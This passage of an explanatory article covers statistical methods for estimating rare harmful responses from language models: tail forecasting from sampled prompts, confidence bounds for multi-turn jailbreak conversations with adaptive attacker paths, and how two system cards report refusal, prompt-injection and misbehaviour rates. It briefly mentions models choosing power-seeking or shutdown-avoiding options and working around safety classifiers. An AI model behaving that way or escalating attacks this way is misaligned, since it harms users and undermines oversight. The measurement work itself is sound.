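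log(share of prompts above the score) = a · score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores by least squares and extend the line. To get the level for one prompt in n, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign in front of b.)

In terms of p, the assumption has a simple consequence. Write p as 10 to the power of minus some number. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies that number by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

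| Share of prompts | Harm probability they reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in a million | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A tester who tried 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no harmful responses, but the forecast is that a few prompts in a much larger deployment will draw harmful responses more than 1% of the time.

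The case for a Gumbel distribution in particular is mostly an analogy. Jones and colleagues note that a language model's error falls along a similar curve with more training, and suggest that drawing more prompts is like optimising for longer. The straight line also has no upper limit, so with enough prompts the forecast always approaches 100%. If no prompt of a given kind can raise the probability of a harmful response above, say, 5%, the forecast will eventually be too high.

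The slope is uncertain because it is fitted to only ten points. An error of up to 30% in either direction could move the last row of the table from 1 in 60 to anywhere between about 1 in 185 and 1 in 25.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

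The Gumbel method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, gave forecasts within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, this rose to 86%. The method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or a factor of about 250, for a bell curve fitted to all the scores.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is surprisingly high for a method that is usually within one. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The typical forecast is useful, but a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be badly wrong, and the method gives no confidence interval. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

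The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. For a safety test, the method that overestimates more often is better.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when users send each prompt once. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve. The chance of at least one failure could be high even when no single prompt had a high probability of causing one, because many small probabilities add up.

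In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one fixed sentence that answers the question, or of a keyword within that sentence, rather than the probability that a judge labels the response harmful. A single run of the model can compute p. But a model can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability of one sentence can be far below the harm probability. Angell and colleagues make this criticism and propose replacing p with their own estimates.

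Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test. For each of 10,000 prompts, they sampled 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 when harmful responses were scarce, and counted how many contained the keyword. Their forecasts of the highest share for any prompt were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the measured value, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half. However, a refusal can also contain the keyword, and shares this large leave less room for forecasting error than probabilities of one in a million.

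Another experiment varied the system prompt and kept the question the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions in which one option was an unwanted action, such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down. The forecast of the highest probability that the model would choose that option was off by an average of 5 percentage points. In the harder cases, where the probability of the unwanted option had stayed below 50% under every evaluation prompt, the average error was 14 points.

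These experiments always drew evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, so they did not test a change in the kind of prompt. The simulated attackers never adapted to the model's replies, and the deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the evaluation sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. Starting from 1,000 prompts, that would require extrapolating by a factor of a million or more, and the straight line has no experimental support over that range.

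### Bounds on whole conversations

People who want help with something harmful may also spread a request over several messages. In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) calculate confidence intervals for the probability that a conversation produces at least one harmful response.

They took 68 harmful goals concerning weapons or cybercrime from HarmBench. For each goal, language models wrote 100 related but milder questions. A conversation is a random sequence of these questions, and the paper defines several ways of drawing it:

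- Random questions, some with a jailbreak added in front.
- A path on which each question resembles the one before. In one version, the last question has to be close to the harmful goal.
- An adaptive path, which tends to move towards the goal after the model answers and away from it after a refusal.

For each goal and each way of drawing conversations, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the responses, and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. For cybercrime with random questions, the median lower and upper limits across goals were 72% and 94% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0% and 7% for Amazon's Nova Premier.

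The limits for Nova Premier are those for 50 conversations with none harmful. This is the best possible result, so the experiment can show that a model is dangerous but can't show that its risk is below 7%.

Each interval is valid only for one artificial distribution of conversations. For Claude Sonnet 4 and cybercrime, the median lower and upper limits were 3% and 21% with random questions, but 20% and 47% on the adaptive path. Neither range is the rate at which real attackers succeed, because the sampling rules are the researchers' guesses about how attackers behave. Someone with a better strategy could succeed more often than the upper limit, and an ordinary user asking about chemistry would presumably get a harmful response far less often.

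Wang and colleagues call their results certificates. The term is fair if it means a statistical guarantee about a stated distribution, but that guarantee does not cover every conversation on the same topic.

### How two developers report their results

AI companies publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days apart in September 2026.

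| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages | Hard conversations based on real use, plus jailbreaks that attacker models wrote |
| Uncertainty | A ± margin | 95% confidence intervals for the fixed jailbreak tests |
| Repeated attempts | 10 conversations for each of 16 scenarios in one test | Success over n attempts in one test, and over 1, 10 and 15 in another |
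| Safeguards | Production filters off; results with and without the public system prompt | Production safeguards off in the jailbreak tests |

Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% ± 0.73% for single requests without a system prompt, and 99.53% ± 0.08% with the system prompt of its consumer service. The share of harmful responses falls from 5.3% to 0.5%, a factor of 11, with no change to the model. Quoting either figure without saying whether the system prompt was used would be misleading.

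The section with these results doesn't define the ± or give the number of prompts or samples per prompt. If the responses are independent, ±0.73 corresponds to about 3,600 responses if it is the margin of a 95% interval, or about 950 if it is one standard error. A reader also can't tell whether the ± includes the variance between prompts.

Anthropic also says its grading is deliberately strict. Many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included details meant to make it safer. The 5.3% is therefore the rate of responses Anthropic wants to examine, and the rate of serious harm is probably lower.

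The same document reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests without a system prompt. This is the only figure in its column without a margin, and readers can't apply the rule of three because the card doesn't state the sample size.

OpenAI gives more information about repeated attempts. On 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on the 8.5% alone, the average success rate per attempt could be from 0.6% (if every scenario is equally vulnerable) to 8.5% (if attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest). OpenAI also plots the rates for one and ten attempts, which readers can use to narrow this range.

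OpenAI built its benchmark's main set of prompts from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Astra made no attempt to cheat in a test with planted opportunities, but OpenAI wrote that this result doesn't show how the model would behave in other settings.

Both companies also report figures closer to a deployment rate, but for misbehaviour by the model, not harmful answers to users. OpenAI simulated Astra's responses to more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found about 53% fewer serious flags than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts come from real use, but OpenAI cautions that outside customers' tasks may differ. The reduction also can't be converted into a number of incidents without the original rate, which OpenAI describes only as very low. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use and found certain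 kinds of misbehaviour, such as working around safety classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of completions, an absolute rate of fewer than 100 per million.

### Rewriting "the model refused 99.9%"

Announcements are usually shorter than system cards. OpenAI writes that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can use these figures to compare the two models on one set of tests, but not to repeat the measurement or calculate its uncertainty.

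Take the sentence "The model refused 99.9% of harmful requests." With invented results, a version that others could check might read:

> Testers sent 500 harmful requests in English to a fixed version of the model, 200 times each. They used temperature 1.0 with no cut-offs, a limit of 1,000 tokens and the public system prompt. Every request started a new conversation, and the service's separate filters were off. The testers chose these numbers in advance and have published the requests. A named classifier, at a stated threshold, labelled 100 of the 100,000 responses harmful, or 0.10%. The 95% interval is 0.08% to 0.12% for these 500 requests, and roughly 0.01% to 0.19% for the wider population they represent. All 100 came from 12 requests. One drew 40, another drew 20, and ten drew four each. For each of the other 488 requests, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a harmful response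 is 1.5%. A person confirmed 90 of the 100 harmful labels, and found no harmful responses among 1,000 chosen at random from those the classifier had not labelled harmful.

The new version replaces "refused" with a count of harmful responses, because a model can answer a harmful request harmlessly without refusing it. It also shows that one request draws a harmful response a fifth of the time, which readers could not tell from the original 99.9%.

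The wider interval is almost five times as wide as the other because two requests account for 60 of the 100 harmful responses. Another list of 500 requests might contain none that draw so many harmful responses, or several. The wider interval is based on a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when so few requests produce most of the harmful responses, so its limits are only rough.

The human check found no harmful responses among 1,000 unflagged ones, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of harmful responses the classifier missed. That is three times the reported rate, so the classifier could have missed more harmful responses than it found. To show that misses add at most 0.01 percentage points to the reported rate, a person would have to read about 30,000 unflagged responses without finding a harmful one.

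To turn the result into a daily number, the developer needs two quantities that the benchmark doesn't provide: how many requests the service receives each day and what fraction are of this kind. If the service receives 10 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is of this kind, users send 1,000 such requests. At a rate of 0.10%, about one of them a day would draw a harmful response, and the wider interval gives a range of roughly 0.1 to 1.9. That range assumes that the classifier is right and that users' requests resemble the 500 in the test. It excludes any harmful responses to the other 9,999,000 requests.
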